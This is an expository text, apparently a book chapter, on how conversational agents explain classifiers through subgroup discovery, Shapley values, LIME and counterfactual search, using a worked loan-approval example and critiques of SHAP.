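The design could be adapted to explain a classifier, though Mohamed did not try this. A developer would add a column containing the classifier's prediction for each record and make one of the predicted classes the target. The conditions that define a group could use features that the classifier never receives. For example, a lender could search for groups, defined by sex or postcode, that it refuses unusually often, although its decision tree uses neither feature.

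### Where the classifier goes wrong

TalkToModel's "mistakes" operation finds groups of cases that a classifier often gets wrong. It marks each prediction in a chosen set of cases as right or wrong, then trains a shallow decision tree to separate the two. The paths to leaves with many errors become rules in the reply.

Slack and colleagues give an example in which a user asks what types of patients over 30 the diabetes model usually gets wrong. One rule in the reply covers 53 patients with a body mass index above 26.95, a glucose level of at most 125 and a further condition on family history. The model is wrong about 62.3 per cent of them. Another rule covers only two patients, who have a lower body mass index and a glucose level above 180.5, and the model is wrong about both. The reply gives the number of patients for each rule, so a careful user can see how little evidence there is for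 the 100 per cent error rate.

Decision trees are related to subgroup discovery, but a tree divides the cases into separate groups, while subgroup discovery scores each description independently and can return groups that overlap. In the lender's data, 30 applicants belong to both "debt above 15" and "income under 40". A tree that split first on whether debt was above 15 would put those 30 in the high-debt branch, and could then use low income only as a condition within each branch.

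The operation also looks only for the model's errors, and it needs the true outcomes to identify them. The loan officer could ask where the classifier goes wrong but not which applicants it refuses most often. TalkToModel can compute the refusal rate for any group the officer names, and can change a feature for everyone in it, but the officer would have to guess which groups to try.

### Groups that share an explanation

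Tools without a conversational interface do more with groups. *Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025) describes an interactive system that lets experts in a field explore and edit groups found by subgroup discovery to check whether a predictive model behaves sensibly. In one case, pharmacy experts examined the patient groups most associated with a return to hospital.

Subgroup discovery can also reduce the number of explanations that someone has to read. Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery*, worked with a software company whose neural network assigns each incident report to one of 30 departments. Fitting a separate local surrogate (here, a weighted sum of the features) to each of 2,000 incidents gives 2,000 explanations, more than anyone has time to read.

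The method starts with all the incidents in one group and fits a single weighted sum to them. It then splits a group in two, choosing the condition that most reduces the error when each part has its own weighted sum, and repeats this until it reaches a set number of groups. The quality of a group depends on how well one explanation fits all its members, not on how often some outcome occurs.

With 25 groups, the explanations matched the network's first choice of department almost as well as the 2,000 separate explanations did, with an F1 score of 0.87 compared with 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement). One group contained incidents whose summaries mentioned "stock" but not "stats", and about 41 per cent of those incidents went to the stock department.

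For the lender's tree, the same approach might separate applicants by income. Below an income of 40, the decision depends on both debt and years in the job, while from 40 upwards it depends only on debt. That would be a useful answer to "How do you decide?", and most agents have nothing like it. But Remil and colleagues needed about three hours to compute 200 groups, so an agent would have to prepare them before the conversation.

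### Patterns and universal statements

An agent that has run subgroup discovery might tell the loan officer, "The lender refuses applicants with debts above 15." This could be a claim about past records, about the classifier's predictions for known applicants, or about every possible applicant:

| Subject of the claim | Full statement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Loan officers refused all 50 past applicants with debts above 15 | Count the records |
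| Predictions | The classifier refuses all 50 of these applicants | Run the classifier on the records and count |
| Every possible input | The classifier refuses anyone with a debt above 15, whatever the other values | Examine the classifier itself |

Subgroup discovery can support claims about recorded data and claims about a classifier's predictions, because both concern a limited number of cases that a program can count. The two kinds of claim can differ, since a classifier does not always reproduce the decisions in its training data.

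The universal claim is true of the lender's tree, but the 50 refusals don't prove it. A different classifier might approve anyone with an income over 100, whatever their debt. If none of the 50 earned that much, that classifier could also refuse them all, and "debt above 15" would still have a refusal rate of 100 per cent.

A perfect pattern can also suggest a false universal claim. Suppose 12 of the 200 applicants have been in their jobs for less than a year, and all 12 also earn under 40. The tree refuses all 12. The loan officer might conclude that the tree refuses every applicant this new to a job, but it would approve one with an income of 60 and a debt of 10.

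Larger groups give stronger evidence about similar applicants, but not proof. If the classifier approved 6 per cent of applicants with debts above 15, a random sample of 50 of those applicants would contain no approvals about 5 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker when a search has picked the group out of thousands, because some groups will look extreme by chance.

### Testing a claim about a group

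*DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) presents a visual tool that does more than count known cases. The user proposes a rule by setting ranges for some features, which define a group. To find counterexamples, the tool searches for altered versions of known group members that the classifier puts in a different class. It lets one feature at a time take any value and keeps the others within the group's ranges. An altered case that is still inside all the ranges disproves the rule.

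In the main DECE example, a medical student suspects that a neural network predicts no diabetes for anyone under 40 with a glucose level below 100. The network predicts that all 167 such patients in the data will stay healthy, so subgroup discovery would find a perfect pattern. But DECE finds altered versions of patient records, still within those limits, that the network classifies as diabetic.

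The student narrows the rule by adding limits on body mass index and a family-history score. The remaining counterexamples have an unusually high number of pregnancies. After the student limits that number too, the only counterexamples left have a blood pressure of 0, which probably stands for missing data. Once the student adds a minimum blood pressure, the rule covers 86 patients and DECE finds no more counterexamples. The student's written conclusion leaves out the limits on pregnancies and blood pressure, so it is broader than the rule that passed the test.

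Another example involves a credit model and fairly wealthy people who want a loan of under 6,000 marks for a car. The model predicts that all 56 men and 29 of the 30 women in this group are good risks. These rates are so similar that subgroup discovery would probably not report a difference. But DECE finds many counterexamples inside the group for the women and none for the men, for whom a larger loan changes the prediction only when it exceeds 10,000 marks. The model therefore treats women less favourably in cases that are very rare in the data.

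Cheng and colleagues wrote these example scenarios to demonstrate the tool. Three medical students tried it for 20 minutes each, which is too little testing to show that people reach correct conclusions with it.

If DECE finds a counterexample to a claim about a group, the claim is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the counterexample. If DECE finds none, the claim may still be false, because the search gradually adjusts a limited number of starting cases and can miss parts of the group. Ruling out every counterexample requires a method that covers all possible inputs, as logic-based tools do for decision trees.

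## Feature relevance scores as answers to why questions

When Ana asks why the lender refused her, an agent can read out her path through the tree. A neural network has no such path, so agents usually answer why questions with feature relevance scores, which measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The scores depend on the method, and conversational agents commonly use Shapley values, LIME and Break Down.

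### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. For a classifier, the players are the features, and the Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and a reference output among them. The reference is typically the model's average prediction over a background dataset, according to *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026), but the arithmetic is easier to follow with a single reference applicant.

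Suppose the agent compares Ana with a reference applicant who has an income of 50, a debt of 4 and 8 years in the job. It codes approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The tree approves the reference applicant and refuses Ana, so the three scores must add up to 0 − 1 = −1.

Let *v*(*S*) be the prediction when the features in the set *S* have Ana's values and the others have the reference applicant's. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the Shapley value of feature *i* among *n* features as

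φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* switches to Ana's value. The first is a weight, which for three features is 1/3 if *S* contains none or both of the other features and 1/6 if it contains one. The agent needs eight model calls:

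| Features with Ana's values | Income | Debt | Years in the job | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Income | 35 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Debt | 50 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Years | 50 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Income and debt | 35 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Income and years | 35 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Debt and years | 50 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| All three | 35 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The scores are:

- Income: 1/3 × (1 − 1) + 1/6 × (0 − 1) + 1/6 × (0 − 1) + 1/3 × (0 − 1) = −2/3
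- Debt: 1/3 × (1 − 1) + 1/6 × (0 − 1) + 1/6 × (1 − 1) + 1/3 × (0 − 0) = −1/6
- Years in the job: −1/6, by the same calculation

The weights reflect how often each feature changes the prediction to refusal when the reference applicant is turned into Ana one feature at a time. The features can be changed in six orders. The refusal comes with the change in income in four of them, with the change in debt in one, and with the change in years in one.

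The number of model calls doubles with each added feature, so eleven features require 2,048 calls for each reference applicant. SHAP, the best-known program for computing these scores, therefore usually estimates them from a sample.

### LIME and Break Down

LIME makes many altered copies of Ana's application, runs the tree on them, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, whose coefficients are the scores. A setting called the kernel width controls how quickly a copy's influence on the fit falls as it becomes less like the original. With a very narrow kernel, almost all the copies that count have an income under 40 and less than 5 years in the job. The tree classifies them all as refusals, so every score is close to 0. With a wider kernel, copies with higher incomes count too, and income gets a clearly positive score because a higher income makes approval more likely.

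Break Down starts from the average prediction over a dataset, sets the features to the instance's values one at a time, and records the change at each step. It uses one order instead of all of them, which is much faster, but the scores depend on the order when features interact. If it starts from the single reference applicant instead of the average, the order income, debt, years assigns the whole −1 to debt. The order income, years, debt assigns it all to years, and the four orders that don't start with income assign it all to income. Ana's Shapley value for each feature is the average of that feature's scores over all six orders.

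### How agents use the scores

Kuźba and Biecek's Titanic chatbot answers why questions with a Break Down plot, which shows how much each feature contributed to the prediction for one passenger. It shows this plot even for "Which feature is the most important?", which could be a question about the whole model. Users' why questions included "why is my chance so low?" and "how was this calculated?" The plot suits the first much better, since it doesn't describe how a random forest reaches its result.

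X-Agent answers why questions with SHAP. It shows a chart in which red features raise the prediction and blue ones lower it, with text explaining how to read it. If a user asks why two people got the same prediction, it shows a chart for each person and leaves the comparison to the user. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a 39-year-old asks why their income is predicted to be at most 50,000 dollars and gets such a chart. The user then asks why the prediction is not the higher class. X-Agent stops using the relevance scores and switches to a counterfactual search, replying that the user would have to be at least 66.3 years old and have a different type of employment. When the user objects that this is hard and asks about changing only occupation, X-Agent suggests tech support.

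TalkToModel chooses among five candidates: LIME with four kernel widths, and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values for any model. Slack and colleagues automated the choice because people often don't know which method to use, although a user can still ask for a particular one. Their test disturbs the features that a method ranks highest and measures how much the model's predicted probability *f* changes:

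Fudge(*f*, *x*, *m*) = (1/*N*) Σ |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* + εₙ ⊙ *m*)|

Here *m* marks the features to disturb with a 1 and the others with a 0, εₙ is the *n*th of *N* draws of random noise, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the unmarked features stay as they are. The method's total score is

Faith = Fudge(*f*, *x*, *m*₁) + Fudge(*f*, *x*, *m*₂) + … + Fudge(*f*, *x*, *m*_K)

where *m*ₖ marks the *k* features with the largest scores, ignoring their signs, and *K* is half the number of features, rounded down. Slack and colleagues use 10,000 draws with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a categorical feature they instead substitute a random value from the dataset 30 per cent of the time. The method with the highest total wins. If two totals are within 0.01 of each other, TalkToModel prefers the method whose ranking is more stable under small changes to the input.

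This test is a sensible way to reject a poor ranking, but it doesn't check the size or sign of any score. It also works badly for a model whose output changes in jumps. The noise is too small to raise Ana's income from 35 to 40, so if the lender's tree outputs only 0 or 1, all five candidates get a total of 0. With three features, *K* is 1, so the test would never disturb her debt and her years in the job together.

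The replies often contain ranks instead of scores. When a user asks how important body mass index is for the diabetes predictions of patients over 30, TalkToModel reports an average rank of 2.86 among eight features and calls the feature "highly important". The user can't tell from this reply whether a higher index raises or lowers the predicted risk.

### What the scores leave out

Ana's Shapley values are correct for the lender's tree, but they don't contain the income threshold of 40. A threshold of 36 or 49 would produce the same eight predictions and therefore the same scores. Plotting the prediction against income would show the threshold.

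Changing both Ana's debt and her years in the job gets her the loan, just as a higher income does, but changing only one does not. Yet the two features have small, equal scores that add up to only half of the income score, which could suggest that they matter little.

The problem goes deeper than small numbers that are easy to misread. Suppose a second lender refuses anyone whose income is under 40, and also anyone who has both a debt over 5 and less than 5 years in the job. With the same reference applicant, Ana's scores at this lender are again −2/3, −1/6 and −1/6. But the changes that would get her a loan are different:

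| Change to Ana's application | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Income raised to 40 | Approve | Refuse |
| Debt cut to 5, with 5 years in the job | Approve | Refuse |
| Income raised to 40 and debt cut to 5 | Approve | Approve |

An agent therefore cannot work out from the scores alone what Ana would have to change. It has to query the classifier again. This limit matters because people tend to read more into such scores than they contain.

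The scores also change with the reference applicant. Here are Ana's scores at the first lender against the original reference and the three other applicants from the lender's data:

| Reference applicant | Income | Debt | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 4, 8 years | −2/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| Carla: income 38, debt 5, 7 years | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Dan: income 55, debt 12, 2 years | −1 | 0 | 0 |
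| Ben: income 30, debt 8, 6 years (refused) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | −5/12 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

All of these are correct, because each row explains a different contrast. Ana's income plays no part in why the lender approved Carla and refused Ana, but it fully explains why the lender approved Dan and refused Ana. Molnar's 2025 post in *Mindful Modeler* about how scores depend on the comparison is subtitled "why height doesn't matter in the NBA". If Dan asks why he was approved and the agent compares him with the first reference applicant, all his scores are 0, because every mixture of their feature values gets the loan. An agent that reports scores should therefore state what it compared the user with.

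When the reference is a whole dataset, there are two ways to fill in the features outside *S*. The interventional version takes their values from all the cases in the data. The observational version takes them only from cases that share the instance's values for the features in *S*. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* argues for the interventional version, against the view of SHAP's developers at the time. The most widely used packages now use that version, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026).

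The interventional version of SHAP runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur in the data, and this can hide a feature's influence completely. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function of two features and data points that all lie on a ring. The function depends on the first feature, but that feature's score is 0 at every point on the ring because the function's values elsewhere cancel the effect. X-Agent uses SHAP to answer questions about whether the model uses a given feature, so in a case like this it could wrongly answer no.

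Bhattacharjee and colleagues also propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that the data includes the unusual combinations. They prove that a feature whose average score, ignoring signs, is close to 0 on the shuffled data has little effect on the model's predictions.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

Researchers who work on logic-based explanations have a more basic objection, that even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it appears in at least one minimal set of changes that alters the prediction. All three of Ana's features are relevant, since her income belongs to both of her sufficient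 reasons, and her debt and her years in the job each belong to one.

Létoffé and colleagues give the example of a model with two features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, it outputs −0.5 if the second is 0 and 1.5 if the second is 1. For an input with both features at 1, only the first is relevant, because it guarantees the output regardless of the second.

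The Shapley values are the other way round, with 0 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. The average output over all four inputs is 0.75, and fixing the first feature at 1 raises it to 1. If the second feature is already fixed at 1, the average is 1.25, and fixing the first at 1 lowers it to 1. These two effects, +0.25 and −0.25, cancel out in the first feature's score.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a classifier in which an irrelevant feature gets the highest relevance score. The classifier has four features and outputs 1 only if the first is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. Changing any one of the last three features would change the output, but changing the first would not. Yet the first feature scores 0.17 and the others −0.12 each.

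A defender might point out that the signs differ, so the first feature counts against the prediction and doesn't compete with the other three as an explanation of it. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that the feature plays no part in either producing this output or changing it. They also computed exact scores for every possible function of four yes-or-no features, leaving out the two constant ones, and found cases where the signs agree. The shares of inputs below follow from their counts:

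| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than 0 | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| The same, with both scores of the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature has a score of 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Marques-Silva and Huang emphasise the share of functions, which makes the problem look more common than it is for a person asking about one prediction. Both columns also treat all functions as equally likely, but training on real data makes some more likely than others. Still, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*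 (2024) extends the criticism to models with numerical outputs, including ones whose output changes smoothly.

### Replies and corrected scores

One published defence of SHAP, which Létoffé and colleagues quote, is that it has contributed to significant discoveries and that its original paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They answer, correctly, that popularity can't establish rigour. A better defence is that Shapley values measure how far a feature's value moves the average prediction, which is different from relevance. In the four-feature example, learning that the first feature is 0 doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8. A developer studying the model may want to know that. But someone who asks why they got a particular decision probably wants to know what it depended on, and for that purpose the criticism holds.

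*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) also questions the usual justification for these scores, calling the relevance of the axioms behind them debatable. It recommends choosing the value function, *v*, separately from the rule that divides its total among the features.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, keep Shapley's rule but replace the value function. In the version they now use, *v*(*S*) is 1 if the instance's values for the features in *S* guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The classes don't need numerical codes, and the scores don't depend on a reference applicant. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) shows that two trees with the same predictions always give the same corrected scores, however they arrange their tests.

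For Ana, *v*(*S*) is 1 when *S* is income and debt, income and years, or all three features. Her corrected scores are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for debt and years. These are the same sizes as before because the original reference applicant passes every test in the tree. If a mixture of Ana's values and that applicant's values still leads to refusal, the values taken from Ana must guarantee it.

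These scores are hard to compute for larger models. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no known method is fast in every case. Any score that is 0 for all irrelevant features and only for them is at least as hard to compute. The program nuSHAP, which *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) presents as the successor to SHAP, therefore samples the orders of features. For complex models it also checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so a set of features can pass even if a counterexample exists outside the sample.

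In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" is too strong. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies iris flowers and 0.00 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits, with most of the other datasets below 0.5. The iris data has only four features, so even unrelated rankings would overlap a good deal. The two programs often disagree on larger problems, which is a reason not to treat either ranking as the only possible answer to a why question.

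Ana can't learn what to change even from exact corrected scores. They are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 at the second lender, although raising her income alone would get her the loan only at the first. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) comes closer, with a score that starts from the minimal sets of changes and divides each set's weight equally among its features. The sets are income alone and debt with years at the first lender, and income with debt and income with years at the second. If all the sets have equal weight, income scores twice as much as each of the other features at both lenders. Ana could learn what to change from the sets themselves, but not once they are added up into one number per feature.

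## Counterfactual questions answered by searching for examples

Unlike a decision tree, a neural network has no leaves to list, so an agent has to search for counterfactual explanations. The search changes an input step by step until the classifier gives the desired prediction, while keeping the input close to the original. It returns one altered instance or a short list of them.

### Wanted prediction plus distance

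Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat this search as the reverse of training. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the network's weights. Their method holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for the *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *x* is the original instance and *y*′ is the wanted output. The first term grows as the network's output moves away from *y*′, so it pushes *x*′ towards the wanted prediction. The second term is the distance from the original, which discourages large changes. The number λ sets the balance between them. The program solves the problem, raises λ and solves it again until the output is close enough to *y*′. For a network that scores diabetes risk from 0 to 1, Wachter and colleagues asked what would give one patient a score of 0.5. The search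 found that a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5 would give 0.51.

Their distance adds up the changes to all the features, after dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median distance of a feature's values from their median, so a change counts for less if the feature varies widely between people. For Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan, the MAD is 4 for income, 2 for debt and 2 for years in the job. Raising Ana's income to 40 has a distance of 5/4 = 1.25. Cutting her debt to 5 and waiting until she has 5 years in the job has a distance of 5/2 + 2/2 = 3.5.

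Changing the distance measure can greatly change the advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year results from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction. They searched for the closest values that would give an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search returned a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the MAD distance, it returned an exam score of 32.4 and an unchanged grade average.

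### Several different examples

One example may not suit the person who asked. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for several at once. Their method, DiCE, chooses *k* examples *c*₁ to *c*ₖ that minimise

(1/*k*) Σ yloss(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*) + (λ₁/*k*) Σ dist(*c*ᵢ, *x*) − λ₂ det(**K**)

The first two terms serve the same purposes as before, averaged over the examples. But yloss stops penalising an example once the probability of the wanted class reaches about 73 per cent, because pushing the output all the way to 1 would require needlessly large changes. That cutoff is still above the usual threshold of 50 per cent, so an example may change more than it has to.

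The last term rewards variety. **K** is a table of similarities, in which the entry for two examples is 1/(1 + the distance between them). For two examples with similarity *s*, its determinant, det(**K**), is 1 − *s*², which is 0 if the examples are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

Suppose the lender replaces its tree with a neural network that makes the same decisions, and Ana asks for two ways to get the loan. DiCE might return these:

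| | Income | Debt | Years in the job | Distance from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana now | 35 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Income example | 41 | 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Debt-and-years example | 35 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 |

The distances in the table are sums, as in Wachter and colleagues' formula, but DiCE averages over the features. This puts the two examples 2 apart and gives a determinant of 0.89. If the second example were simply an income of 40, the two would be only 0.08 apart, with a determinant of 0.15. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. With those weights and no penalty from yloss, the varied pair scores −0.39 and the pair of incomes scores 0.08. DiCE selects the pair with the lower score, which is the varied pair, even though it is further from Ana on average.

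Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets, including two about credit. Nearly all of its examples were distinct and had the desired prediction, even when it had to produce ten at a time. But the examples were further from the original input than those from methods that ignored variety.

The original version of DiCE needs the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Decision trees and random forests have no useful gradient because their output changes in jumps. The agents below explain tree-based models, so they must use a variant of DiCE that searches without gradients.

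### Which conditions reach the search

DiCE lets a user specify which features may change and what range each value must stay in. To answer Ana's question about getting the loan without a higher income, it could vary only her debt and her years in the job. She could also require her debt to stay above 3, which Glass-Box does not allow. But each range applies to one feature, so she could not require her debt to be below a tenth of her income.

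The agents built on DiCE pass on much less:

| System | Which features may change | Which values they may take |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE itself | Any set the user chooses | Any range the user chooses for each feature |
| TalkToModel | No way to specify | No way to specify |
| X-Agent | One feature that the user names | No way to specify |
| Explainability Assistant | Nothing in the published request | Training-data ranges, which developers set |

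TalkToModel's request cannot include Ana's condition, because it contains only a dataset, a number of examples and a class. She could first set her debt to 5 and then ask for counterfactuals, but the search could change her debt again. When a user asks for the minimum change, TalkToModel requests one example. Slack and colleagues call this example minimal, but DiCE does not guarantee that it is.

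Nguyen and colleagues explain that when a user asks about changing only one feature, such as occupation, X-Agent restricts DiCE's search to that feature. The reference question it matches to such requests has room for only one feature, so the user cannot name two, rule one out or set a limit.

The Explainability Assistant, the newest of these agents, is no more flexible in this respect. The counterfactual request in Krjutškov and colleagues' example contains only a record number. In the version for heart disease, Barbu and colleagues set ranges based on the training data. These ranges are a sensible default, but they are the same for every patient, regardless of what that patient can change.

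The language model in that version also cannot sort through the results afterwards, because Barbu and colleagues never send it the output of any function, to protect patient data. If a user rejects a suggestion with "not that one", the model has no record of what the suggestion was. The search is also unnecessary here. The classifier is a decision tree with a maximum depth of 4, and therefore at most 16 leaves, so the agent could list every route to a different prediction.

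### What a list of examples leaves open

Each example is easy to verify by running the classifier on it, but the list as a whole is much less informative and may not even contain the nearest successful change. Ana's income example uses 41 when 40 would be enough, and her other example includes an extra year in the job and a further cut in debt. A search that improves its answer in small steps can stop where no small step helps, even if a better answer exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result, which makes a poor answer less likely but does not rule it out.

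The examples also do not show where approval begins and ends. Ana cannot tell from an example with a debt of 4 and 6 years in the job whether a debt of 5 with 5 years in the job would be enough. If she went halfway towards both examples, with an income of 38, a debt of 7 and 4.5 years in the job, the lender would refuse her, because cases between approved ones can still be refused.

Mothilal and colleagues estimated how well a person could guess a model's decision boundary from counterfactual examples. In place of a person, they used a simple program that gives each new input the class of whichever is closest, one of the examples or the original instance. On an income dataset, with four examples and inputs close to the original, the program's F1 score for the desired class was 0.44, compared with 0.19 for LIME. The examples were more informative than LIME's scores, but the program was still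 far from a perfect score of 1.

An agent's wording can hide this gap. X-Agent's answer that a user would have to be "at least 66.3" years old came from a single example with that age. The agent's template adds "at least" because the new age is higher than the user's. The search does not show that 66 would be too young or that 70 would work. An accurate answer would have been "for example, at an age of 66.3".

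A search can miss examples that exist, as Mothilal and colleagues' results illustrate. On the data about reoffending, none of the simpler search methods could produce more than six examples for any person, while DiCE found up to ten. Someone using only the simpler methods could have wrongly concluded that no more existed. An agent whose search fails should therefore tell Ana that it found no way to get the loan by changing her debt alone, rather than that no such way exists.

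### Advice that people can act on

An example can produce the desired prediction and still be useless as advice. Mothilal and colleagues show four suggestions for an applicant who a model predicts will default on a loan from LendingClub, an online lender. All four include a better loan grade, which is assigned by LendingClub, not the applicant. One also shortens the applicant's credit history from 26 years to 23.

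Infeasible examples are common when a search changes each feature independently. On the income data, nearly 80 per cent of DiCE's examples changed the person's education, and more than a third of those were infeasible. Most of the infeasible ones gave the person a higher degree without increasing their age. For people who already had advanced degrees, about half of the changes in education were infeasible because they replaced the degree with a lower one.

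Mothilal and colleagues filter out impossible advice after the search. A user states that one feature affects another, for example that more education means a higher age, and the program discards examples that change the cause without the effect. This may leave few examples or none, and the researchers acknowledge that building the rules into the search would be more efficient.

Wachter and colleagues defend leaving out causal rules, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public, and that advice is only one use of a counterfactual. People can also use one to check their data for errors or to contest a decision. In the law school example, the final counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white. Neither student could act on that, but it showed that the network's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race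 unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

That is a good defence of counterfactuals as evidence about a model, but it doesn't help Ana, who wants to know what to do and needs to tell the agent which changes she can manage. Mothilal and colleagues anticipated this need and describe the first set of examples as a starting point, after which users add their own constraints and search again. Conversation suits this process well, but the agents built on DiCE mostly leave out the requests this requires.

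### Whether the advice outlasts the model

DiCE assumes that the model does not change, but Ana would need three more years to reach 6 years in her job, and lenders retrain their classifiers as new data arrives. If the income threshold moved from 40 to 42, a raise to 41 would no longer get her the loan. The smallest possible change is the most likely to fail after retraining, as it is when a surrogate tree has errors. Aiming further past the threshold gives some protection, but then Ana has to earn or repay more than the present model requires.

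Wachter and colleagues offer two remedies. The lender could freeze the model for each applicant, so that the version that refused Ana also judges her next application. Or it could promise by contract to approve her if she meets the terms of the counterfactual within a set period. Either would make the advice dependable, but the lender must be willing to honour an old decision rule, even if newer data shows that it approves people who don't repay.

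A contract would also need to cover a range of values, whereas an example gives only exact ones. Ana's income example specifies an income of 41, a debt of 10 and 3 years in the job. By the time she earns 41, she will probably have a different debt and more years in the job, or a new employer, so she will no longer match the example. A usable promise would have to cover ranges, such as any income of at least 40 with any debt of at most 15, and a search for examples does not produce them.

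## Symbolic counterfactual queries

A search for examples can't fully answer a symbolic counterfactual query, whose terms or answer are conditions on features, such as "any debt of at most 5". Here are five such questions that Ana or the loan officer might ask, with the answers from the lender's tree:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| If Ana's income stays at 35, what would get her the loan? | Any debt of at most 5, together with at least 5 years in the job |
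| What if her debt also stays at 10? | Nothing would |
| Does the lender refuse everyone with a debt above 15? | Yes |
| What is the decision for someone who earns 35, if the officer knows nothing else? | Approval with a debt of at most 5 and at least 5 years in the job, otherwise refusal |
| The lender may switch to a tree that uses 45 where this one uses 40. Which income would get Ana the loan under both? | Any income of at least 45 |

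### Checking whether conditions can hold together

All five answers depend on satisfiability, which means that some set of values meets every condition at once. Some of the conditions come from the question and the rest from the tree's paths:

| Path | Conditions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | Income at least 40, debt at most 15 | Approve |
| B | Income under 40, at least 5 years in the job, debt at most 5 | Approve |
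| C | Income at least 40, debt above 15 | Refuse |
| D | Income under 40, at least 5 years in the job, debt above 5 | Refuse |
| E | Income under 40, under 5 years in the job | Refuse |

For the first question, a program adds "income is 35" to each approving path. This contradicts path A but is compatible with path B, whose other two conditions are the answer. If Ana's debt also has to stay at 10, path B fails too. Every approved application follows path A or path B, so this proves that she cannot get the loan on those terms.

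The program tests a claim about all applicants by searching for a counterexample. To test whether the lender refuses everyone with a debt above 15, it looks for an approved applicant with such a debt. Paths A and B both rule this out, so the claim holds for every possible applicant, including those unlike anyone in the lender's records. If the officer had asked about debts above 5, path A would still be satisfiable, and any solution, such as an income of 50 with a debt of 10, would disprove the claim.

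When the officer knows only the income, the program adds "income is 35" to all five paths and finds that B, D and E remain possible. Each of these paths describes a group of applicants and the decision they would get.

To answer the question about two trees, the program pairs each approving path in the current tree with each approving path in the new one. Given Ana's debt of 10 and her 3 years in the job, only one pair is possible, and it requires an income of at least 40 under the current tree and at least 45 under the new one. An income of 42 would get her the loan now, but not after the lender switched to the new tree.

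### How REASONX evaluates a query

ReasonX, the tool by State and colleagues, automates this kind of reasoning. It stores every path as a list of linear constraints, each of which compares a weighted sum of features with a number. Descriptions of applicants and the user's own conditions take the same form, so the tool can combine them all. It has seven operators:

| Operator | Result |
|---|---|
| inst | The paths of a tree that lead to a given class with at least a given confidence |
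| {U} | The user's own constraints |
| cross | Every combination of one entry from each list, with their constraints joined |
| sat | The combinations that some values can satisfy |
| π | What the constraints imply for chosen features or instances |
| inf | The constraints with a distance, or another linear function, at its lowest value |
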